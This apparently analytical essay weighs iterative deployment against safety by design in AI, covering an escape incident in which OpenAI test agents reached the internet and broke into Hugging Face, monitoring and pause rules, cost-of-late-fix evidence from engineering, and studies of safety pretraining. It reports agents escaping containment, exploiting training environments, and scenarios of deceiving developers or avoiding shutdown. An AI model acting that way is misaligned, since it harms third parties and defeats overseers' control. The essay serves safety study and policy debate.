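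The episode shows a weakness in putting off defining the later levels. A developer can easily promise strict safeguards for models that are years away. By the time it has to define them, the models are valuable and its rivals are close behind. Detailed rules written in 2023 might well have been wrong, but the vague ones were easy to withdraw. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks anyway. It was evidently still willing to pause, but outsiders no longer had a written commitment to hold it to.

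### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, the company won't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first got out of OpenAI's closed test environment and onto the internet. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and OpenAI's staff didn't notice the attack for several days (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). The models were running without the restrictions that OpenAI puts on its public products. The company hadn't yet extended its fuller monitoring to all such tests or required staff to stop a test when they couldn't quickly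 rule out a real problem.

The incident is a hard test of the case for learning in steps, partly because the harm came before release, when most safeguards were meant to apply. Hugging Face was harmed even though it was not a customer trying out a new release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A developer that waits until release to add its strongest protections can't prevent an accident like that.

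OpenAI had also received the kind of early warning this approach relies on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Learning from small failures requires acting on them, and OpenAI had weeks to do so.

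OpenAI's investigation also found a deeper fault: its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Advocates of safety by design can fairly point out that stronger containment during the test would not have fixed this fault. Defenders of learning in steps can reply that the fault became clear only because OpenAI studied its models' behavior, and that the company can now correct it in training.

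Besides pausing some training, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which takes considerable compute, and tightened the isolation of its research systems. Staff who receive a serious alert must now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company then ran the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in that test the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

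That result is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened. The old tool had also raised an alert in time, so the rule about pausing probably matters more than the faster alarm.

A second failure, in September, was a fairer test. Another model in training got onto the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI responded much faster than after the first failure, though it still hadn't learned to keep its models contained. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

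### Protections at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI said it now divides its protections among three stages. In the research stage, it trains and tests a model in closed environments. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and the last stage is public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI relies on different protections as a model gains access to more people and systems. During research, when it is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It no longer trains frontier models with live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out to test the isolation. Employees may then let a model use the wider internet, company messages and code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. Isolation offers less protection at that point,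 so OpenAI depends more on the model's own alignment, limits in the surrounding software and real-time monitoring.

For each move, reviewers have to judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case requires the developer to show why it should be allowed to proceed. In June, by contrast, staff let a test continue because they didn't think an alert was enough reason to stop it.

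These rules move OpenAI closer to safety by design. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is rewriting its framework and building in alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI adopted this approach through trial and error, and only after a break-in at another company.

OpenAI wants the whole industry to adopt something similar. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed limit on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

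Common limits would remove the competitive disadvantage that led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. But they would have the same measurement problem as that commitment. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Whether AI can learn as aviation did

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its frontier launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic*, writing that iterative deployment is trial and error and "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes his warning that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable.

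His second point matters more, because almost every technology sometimes fails. Suppose a developer learns enough from failures to halve the number of serious ones with each generation of models, from eight to four to two. If the damage from each failure triples with each generation, from $1 million to $3 million to $9 million, the total damage still rises from $8 million to $12 million to $18 million. Learning from failures makes people safer only if the number of failures falls faster than the damage from each one grows.

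Robinson therefore wants AI companies to adopt the layered protections and slow, careful planning of nuclear power plants and busy airports. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as asking for "something much closer to perfection the first time." OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

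Aviation and nuclear power were not always so careful, though. Tom's Hardware points out that they learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. The United States now has more than 44,000 flights a day and has averaged about one fatal accident a year over the past two decades, according to If Anyone Builds It's *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*. That is about one fatal accident per 16 million flights. Investigators may write nearly 200 pages on a single accident. A defender of iterative deployment could therefore cite aviation as a success for trial and error, and blame the July incident on OpenAI's failure to act on its first errors.

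Robinson answers that some AI failures may be impossible to reverse. After an air crash, engineers can study the wreckage and fix the other planes. If humans permanently lost control of AI, they would have no chance to apply what they learned. If each of ten successive models carried a 2% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

Developers of most products can still learn in steps despite this answer. For example, a developer can compensate a customer whose files its agent deleted, then fix the agent. But the answer is a reason not to wait for a first accident when the harm could be permanent. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it uses AI auditors to search for failures it considers too serious to risk in real use. However, developers may not know beforehand which failures are permanent, and the agents in July escaped from an environment that was supposed to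 make testing safe.

Robinson's alternative is hard to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can plan for near-perfection because they know a good deal about how a reactor core can fail. Nobody understands AI failures that well, which is why Karnofsky favored rough rules and frequent revision. Robinson accepts that alignment is unsolved and that current tests can't guarantee good behavior after release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his conclusion that the danger grows as companies let their models get smarter before these problems are solved. His standard would probably require developers to hold back more capable models until the science improves.

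OpenAI says it already holds models back when it needs to, so much of the dispute is over who decides that the evidence is good enough. In November the company signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behavior. The four will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They could catch problems that OpenAI's staff miss or play down. But they depend on OpenAI for their access, unlike US air accident investigators, who work for a government agency.

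## What late safety fixes have cost in other engineering

Learning from systems in use makes sense only if developers can afford to fix the faults they find. Advocates of early design often say that a flaw costs ten or a hundred times as much to fix late as early. This claim comes mostly from software, where the evidence for it is old and limited. The evidence from physical engineering is stronger, but people can easily confuse the cost of late fixes there with the cost of stricter rules.

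### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Software engineer Barry Boehm described in a 1976 paper how fixing an error costs more the later it is done, and he made the pattern famous in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He used figures from large systems at IBM, the aerospace company TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. Fixing an error in the requirements (the statement of what the software must do) cost about 5 times as much during design, 10 times as much during coding and 50 times as much during testing as it did while engineers were still writing the requirements. On one of his curves for large projects, the cost rose a hundredfold before customers received the software. It rose much less on his curve for small projects.

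There is good reason to expect some increase in cost when fixes come late. McConnell (2001) points out that changing one sentence in the requirements can require changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

But the data behind the curves are hard to check. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation of the effect to Boehm's book or his related papers. The four companies' individual data points aren't available, and it is unclear whether "cost" in the TRW and GTE data meant hours of work or money.

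Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than one during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. They also reported that good architecture can greatly reduce the ratio even for large critical systems, because most fixes then affect only a small part of the program. On one missile defense system with a million lines of code, design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to code and tests.

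Many people who repeat the figure leave out these qualifications. One popular chart shows a hundredfold increase and credits it to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to the technology news site Slashdot, Laurent Bossavit investigated the chart's origins and concluded that the institute was an internal training program for IBM employees. He found no data to support the chart, and any that once existed would date from 1981 or earlier.

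### NASA's estimate for spacecraft

Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated how the cost of errors rises over the course of projects that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. They used three methods: a bottom-up calculation, a breakdown of total project costs, and a top-down calculation for a hypothetical project.

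| When engineers find the requirements error | Relative cost of fixing it |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Manufacturing | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and testing | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The last range is wide enough to support very different arguments. A guide from IfSE, a British body for systems engineers, cites the study but simply states that an error costing $1 to fix at the requirements stage will cost $250 to fix in operation.

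Menzies and his co-authors also criticize the NASA team for listing nine sets of figures as coming from studies when only Boehm's was based on real cost data. Four were fictitious examples, and another was a pen-and-paper exercise. This criticism applies more to the team's literature review than to its own estimates, which drew on five NASA projects. Those estimates are reasonable evidence that late fixes to spacecraft are expensive, though they don't support a precise multiplier.

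### A search for the effect in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. The projects included banking systems, web portals and medical devices, and the typical one had a team of six, lasted two months and produced about 4,200 lines of code. Developers timed their own work to the minute and recorded where each defect arose and where they removed it. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. The table gives the results for errors in the requirements.

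| Where developers removed the error | Median time per error | Time that 90% of errors stayed within |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design inspection | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Testing of single units | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration testing | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System testing | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

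The differences in this table weren't statistically significant. Across all the projects, the only significant increase was for errors made in planning, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

For projects of this kind, this is strong evidence against a tenfold increase in fix time but weaker evidence against a modest one, because fix times varied so much that the test could easily have missed a doubling. In all four groups of defects that reached integration testing, the median fix took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long in that phase as in the earliest one. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* analyzed 7,000 defects from another project and found that fix time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between mistake and discovery. At that rate, a defect found four phases after the mistake takes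 about twice as long to fix as one found a phase after it.

The study also stopped at delivery. Menzies and his co-authors reply that older studies found large increases before delivery, so some sign of the effect should have appeared. That is a fair answer to Boehm's curves, but Boehm and Basili's hundredfold figure concerns fixes after delivery, which the study can't test. All 171 projects also used a management method designed to catch defects early. The employer of two of the researchers had developed and promoted that method. The study measured the work of fixing each defect, but not the defect's severity or any harm it did.

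### Why the results differ

Project size probably explains much of the difference. SEBoK's *Economic Value of Systems Engineering* describes an analysis of 161 software projects in which poor early work on architecture and risk led to rework averaging 18% on projects of 10,000 lines of code and 91% on projects of 10 million. Most of the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied had fewer than 10,000 lines.

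Tools have also changed since 1976, when programmers still used punched cards. By 2012, Facebook was sending a new version of its whole program to its servers every day, which took about 30 minutes. McConnell argued in 2001 that newer methods hadn't changed the pattern, because code and tests still depend on the requirements. The later data suggest that, at least on small projects, changing that code and those tests now takes little effort.

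Late fixes can cost more in hardware than in software, because a manufacturer may have to replace its tooling and repair every unit it has sold, while a software company can often send everyone the same update. In *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, Tan, Otto and Wood (2017) studied drone development at a large aerospace company and found that mistakes in the concept phase took more than ten times as much rework if engineers discovered them late. They also cite a report from Ricoh, which makes office machines, that fixing a design defect cost $35 during design and $690,000 in the field.

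Tan and his co-authors also found that the drone engineers revised more than half of their concept-phase decisions. Early mistakes were expensive, which is a reason to take more care at the start. But engineers who are wrong that often will also design some early safeguards badly, however careful they are.

### Safety changes at half-built nuclear plants

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required safety changes at reactors already under construction. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that these reactors had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke cites *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected costs for 349 reactors in several countries.

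Pielke attributes the extra cost to physical rework and redesign, since the figures exclude interest. But the figures don't isolate the cost of late changes, because stricter rules would have made reactors more expensive even if engineers had known about them from the start. Costs were also rising before the accident, by 190% over the period among the 48 reactors that began construction between 1967 and 1978 and were finished before it, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*. The best comparison would be with American plants begun soon after the new rules had settled, but there was a long break in new construction.

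Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined the rising cost of one common reactor design in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020). Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, became more expensive even though its design stayed the same, mainly because the amount of steel installed per hour of work fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%.

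Late changes caused some of that, because engineers kept altering designs to meet new requirements and crews had to redo finished work. But workers also lost time waiting for tools and materials, which had little to do with safety. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in containment costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site. Inspections slow work on new plants too, so that share doesn't measure the cost of late changes.

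Comparing the same job at different times is a better way to isolate the effect of doing it late. *Labor Productivity Adjustment Factors* (Riordan, 1986), written for the NRC, gives a method. It starts with the hours a job takes in new construction and adds a percentage for each condition that makes the job harder. Most changes need no adjustment until a plant is about 70% complete. The table adds up Riordan's highest figures for access, crowding and work during a shutdown, and shows the totals at different levels of radiation.

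| Where the crew does the job | Hours, compared with new construction |
|---|---|
| Plant less than about 70% complete | 1 |
| Nearly complete plant | up to 1.8 |
| Operating plant during a shutdown, no radiation | up to 2.2 |
| The same, in full protective clothing | up to 2.7 |
| The same, in high heat and radiation that limit each worker to half an hour per shift | up to 7.8 |

The last figure is high because a worker normally does about three hours of direct work in a shift. If radiation limits that to half an hour, the job needs six times as many shifts, even before allowing for how much protective clothing and heat slow the work.

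Riordan's example of a valve replacement lets us separate the labor added by a stricter rule from the labor added by meeting it late. Suppose a new rule requires four heavier valves in a cooling system. In a new plant, installing the original valves takes 5,688 hours and installing the heavier ones takes 10,080, so the rule would have added 4,392 hours had it applied from the start. In a nearly finished plant, workers have to remove the old valves, which Riordan assumes takes as long as installing them, and then fit the new ones in a cramped vault. With Riordan's factors for that kind of space, the job takes (5,688 + 10,080) × 1.6, or about 25,200 hours. About 4,400 of those hours come from the stricter rule and about 20,800 from meeting it late, so meeting the rule late takes 5.7 times as much extra labor as meeting it from the start.

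Riordan based the factors largely on the judgment of cost estimators and intended them to give only rough estimates. The factors also leave out the cost of engineers, other support staff and delay. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) criticizes Lovering and her co-authors for leaving out interest, which can be large for a plant that stands unfinished. If a company has borrowed $4 billion at 10% a year, a two-year delay adds $840 million in interest. For a large plant, the interest could easily exceed the cost of the late work.

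### When to build a safeguard early

These multipliers apply only to flaws that turned out to exist. A developer deciding whether to build a safeguard doesn't yet know whether the hazard is real, but a simple calculation can account for this uncertainty.

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit if the developer builds it at the start. The hazard is real with probability *p*. If the developer waits and the hazard is real, the late fix costs *m* and the harm done in the meantime costs *h*. Waiting therefore costs *p* × (*m* + *h*) on average, and building early is better when

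*p* × (*m* + *h*) > 1

With *p* = 5%, *m* = 10 and *h* = 0, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5, while building early costs 1, so the developer should wait even though a late fix costs ten times as much. If the hazard would also do 30 units of harm before the fix (*h* = 30), the expected loss from waiting rises to 2, and the developer should build early.

The next table shows how likely a hazard must be for an early safeguard to be worthwhile. The values of *m* come from the evidence above but are only illustrative because the studies measured different kinds of cost.

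| Cost of the late fix (*m*) | Source of the figure | Probability needed if *h* = 0 | Probability needed if *h* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Typical increase by integration testing in small software projects | 67% | 3.2% |
| 5 | Small, noncritical software after delivery | 20% | 2.9% |
| 5.7 | Valves in a nearly finished nuclear plant | 18% | 2.8% |
| 10 | Concept-phase mistakes in drones | 10% | 2.5% |
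| 100 | Large software systems after delivery | 1% | 0.8% |

If a hazard does no harm before the fix, the value of an early safeguard depends heavily on how much the late fix would cost. If the harm is large, an early safeguard becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 3% or less in every row. The long argument over how much more late fixes cost in software therefore matters much less for serious hazards than for ordinary bugs.

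A developer may still put off safety work when doing it early would be better for society. If the developer bears only 2% of the harm, its expected cost of waiting in the earlier example is 5% × (10 + 0.02 × 30), or 0.53, while the expected cost to everyone, including the developer, is 5% × (10 + 30), or 2.

The calculation also assumes that the early safeguard works. Designers may misunderstand the hazard, and if the safeguard has only a 40% chance of working, it saves an average of 0.8 units (40% of 2), which is less than it costs. Waiting would then be better, provided that the harm is no worse than expected and the developer can still fix the problem.

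Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a change to an existing nuclear plant, it has to consider how the change would affect risk to the public and how much installation and any downtime or construction delay would cost, according to FindLaw. It also has to consider whether making the plant more complex would make it less safe. Pielke reports that a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to set clearer limits on when it can require design changes during construction.

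### What the rule implies for AI

Supporters of safety by design generally think that *m* and *h* are large. If Leveson is right that many accidents come from interactions between parts, a late fix may require changes to several parts, which would raise *m*. People who fear a permanent loss of control over AI think *h* could be so large that even a small *p* justifies early work.

Supporters of iterative deployment tend to think *p* is low for any particular hazard designers imagine in advance, and that early safeguards often miss the hazards that turn out to be real. They also expect *m* to be low because software is easy to update, and *h* to be low while systems are still weak. These assumptions are reasonable for a customer-service model that sometimes gives wrong answers, but much less so for an agent that can break into other companies' computers, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

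For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, *m* can be low, because the developer can add a filter or do more post-training, then replace the model for every customer at once. But a late fix may be less effective than an early one, and experiments comparing early and late safety training can measure the difference.

A fix that requires new pretraining costs much more, but the developer can often include it in the next model it already plans to train. Suppose retraining immediately would cost 20 units and including the fix in the next planned run would cost 2. Waiting is better only if the current model would do less than 18 units of harm before the next one replaces it.

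Fixing an AI system late can be more expensive once other software depends on it, much as surrounding pipes and cables make late changes to a nuclear plant more expensive. If thousands of companies have built products around an agent with broad access to email and files, restricting that access could break many of those products. The companies may need months to adapt, even though the developer can change its model in a day.

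Safety flaws in released weights are harder to fix because anyone can copy the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies or make people install a safer version. The closest parallel in the software record is the two US spacecraft failures in 1999 that McConnell mentions, in which engineers had no chance to correct the errors in the field. Unlike a lost spacecraft, though, a dangerous model can remain in use and keep doing damage for years.

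Suppose a flaw does 10 units of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the flaw after three months at a cost of 10 units, the total loss is 40. If the chance that the hazard is real (*p*) is 5%, the expected loss from waiting is 2. If the developer has instead released the weights and people use them for three years, the harm comes to 360 and the expected loss is 18. An early safeguard costing 1 unit would then be worthwhile even if *p* were only 0.3%, provided that users couldn't simply remove the safeguard.

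A developer can still reasonably release the weights of a model too weak to do much harm. But keeping a more dangerous model on the developer's own servers is an early safety decision, because it lets the developer fix the model cheaply later. Boehm and Basili's point about architecture applies here too. A developer that from the start builds in monitoring, narrow permissions and a way to withdraw the model can respond more cheaply to hazards it didn't foresee.

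## Experiments on building safety into training

A developer can replace a hosted model in a day, but the new version is safer only if the fix lasts. Since 2023, researchers have trained sets of similar language models that differ mainly in when safety measures were added during training. Adding them early worked better in most of these comparisons. How early they must be added, and whether the advantage holds for large models, depend heavily on what the developer wants to prevent.

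### Safety in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two small chat models, from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families, with the pretrained models they came from. Safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of answers to harmful requests. Later in the answers, the chat models' word choices were much like those of the pretrained models.

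The Llama chat model began its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time, and that opening accounted for most of its safety. The pretrained Llama, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to about 69% of the requests. Starting its answers with an apology and a refusal reduced that figure to about 2%. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to begin one.

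The usual post-training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers hardly ever write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for further training to penalize. The model can then look safe in ordinary tests and still be fragile. Qi and colleagues also link the shortcut to an earlier finding that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, often for a customer's purposes) can weaken refusals even if the new data are harmless.

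But post-training doesn't have to be this shallow. Qi and colleagues deepened its effect by adding training examples in which an answer starts badly and recovers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe wording about three times as strongly as a standard method. The gain was nearly as large 20 to 100 tokens into an answer. So developers could fix some of the weakness by changing how they do post-training.

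### Labeling bad text during pretraining

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate insults along with everything else, and post-training then has to teach it not to. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by changing pretraining itself. In their most successful method, software scored each sentence of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model still read the bad sentences, but it learned them as examples of bad text. When the researchers used the model, they gave it the "good" label and had it generate text from there.

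The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters (weights), and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. On a scale where 1 means certainly offensive, the ordinary model's writing averaged 0.0141 and the labeled model's averaged 0.0011, a nearly thirteenfold reduction.

They also trained some models in the ordinary way at first and added the labels later. On a measure of how often models produced personal information, models labeled throughout training scored 0.0013, those labeled for only the last half scored 0.0018, and those labeled for only the last tenth scored 0.0023. Even a tenth is a larger share than developers usually gave to fine-tuning at the time, which was typically less than 2% of their training compute. When another model searched for prompts that would draw out personal information, it needed ten rounds to make the model labeled from the start produce as much as a late-labeled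 model did after one.

Scoring the text takes little compute because a much smaller model can do it. The model trained on labeled text matched the ordinary one on tests of language understanding but did somewhat worse at writing code. The researchers measured success with the same scoring software that had supplied the labels, which may make the method look better than it is. They also tested the models against hostile prompts but not further training, so the study provides little evidence about whether the method's effects would last.

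### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did test durability. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, then gave them all similar safety training. The models then looked equally safe, complying with almost no harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned each model on school math problems, which are unrelated to safety, and repeated the test.

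| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the math training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags on harmful passages | 8.4% |

A developer that tested only before the math training would have seen no benefit from the early safety work. This matters most for models that customers fine-tune, but it also applies when developers train their own models on new tasks.

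Surprisingly, removing everything but the safest text (second row) made the model less safe, probably because it had never seen harmful material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. Rewriting harmful text helped more. For example, Maini and colleagues had a model turn a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) similarly found that models pretrained on more toxic language were more toxic at first, but that post-training then removed the toxicity more easily, up to a point.

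The timing of the tags also mattered. After the math training, models first trained on the tags in post-training complied with about 30% of harmful requests, nearly four times the rate of models trained on them in pretraining.

The model's general ability held up on nine standard tests, but preparing the training text took a lot of computation for a model this small. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, and reading a token takes about two. If Maini and colleagues scored all their text with the 7-billion-parameter model they describe, scoring took about 14 billion calculations per token, while training took about 10 billion. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, scoring would add about 3% to the computation needed for training. The team published its 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, so other developers don't have to generate them again.

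Later tests were less favorable. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained variants of one of these filtered models to misbehave, the variants weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works much better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Before training some of the models, they removed biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They used a list of terms to flag documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents.

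O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. They had found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original four-choice test. On a stricter version in which the models couldn't compare the options, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of general ability in these models.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. The two worked about equally well at first. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge. The filtered models also withstood up to 300 million tokens of training on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards could. That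 is only about one two-thousandth of the text the models were originally trained on, and the researchers accept that a determined attacker could go further.

The classifier used 0.83% as many calculations as training the model, but filtering appears to have taken a larger share of chip time. It used 80 chips for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 chip-hours. A later project reported about 20,000 chip-hours for training a model of the same size on the same amount of text. By that measure, filtering added about 14%. Both percentages fall as models grow, because a filter processes each document once regardless of the model's size.

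Developers have found smaller effects when they filter cautiously. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of medium-sized Anthropic models. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the measured knowledge. Performance on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. A stricter setting would have removed more, but with a greater risk to the models' knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

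Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier can make a poor filter. Their most accurate classifier, built on a large Claude model, was too expensive to run on all the text, so they used it to check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The resulting filter didn't reduce dangerous knowledge at all. They had measured the classifiers' accuracy on AI-written documents, which may not resemble the real web closely enough.

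O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for biology but backfires for harmful requests because knowledge and behavior differ. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. Rudeness or willingness to help a criminal requires no special facts, and a model can pick it up from almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. This explanation fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it directly across many kinds of harm.

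### Stories about well-behaved AI

Training text also includes a great deal about AI itself, much of it fiction in which machines turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse. They used the same model size as O'Brien and colleagues and added synthetic documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These made up about 1% of the training text. Then they gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

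| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the good examples helped far more than removing the bad ones, and the benefit extended to scenarios the team had written no documents about. After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

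The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45%. Some scores fell further, including from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. The team couldn't check how much of this was chance because repeating the training was too expensive.

The most useful result for developers is that they can get most of the benefit by adding the documents late. Adding them throughout pretraining left 13.2% of the model's choices misaligned after post-training. Adding a tenth as many in a short extra stage at the end left 15.2% misaligned, and general ability fell by only two points. That stage used about 1 billion tokens, which at the full run's rate would take fewer than 40 chip-hours, compared with 20,000 for the full run. So a developer doesn't have to decide before training starts, and can rewrite the documents and try again.

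Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that earlier isn't always better. They started the same measures at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through. When models generated answers in the usual way, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the most robust models, especially after harmless fine-tuning. Starting at the beginning worked better when software steered the model toward safe answers as it wrote. Korbak and colleagues got better results from labeling text throughout training, but their models that received labels late had already spent at least half of training learning to imitate bad text. It may be easier to add good examples late in training than to undo bad habits the model has already learned.

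### Tests on larger models

Tice and colleagues' model was far less capable than frontier models, and its post-training left out the heavy reinforcement learning now used to train models to reason. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful results, such as a correct proof or working code. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an experiment that included this training. Tomek Korbak, who had also led the 2023 study, led the work.

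His team took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and left a third alone. All three then went through reasoning training but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the untouched copy. When the models worked as agents, the team found no significant difference among the three.

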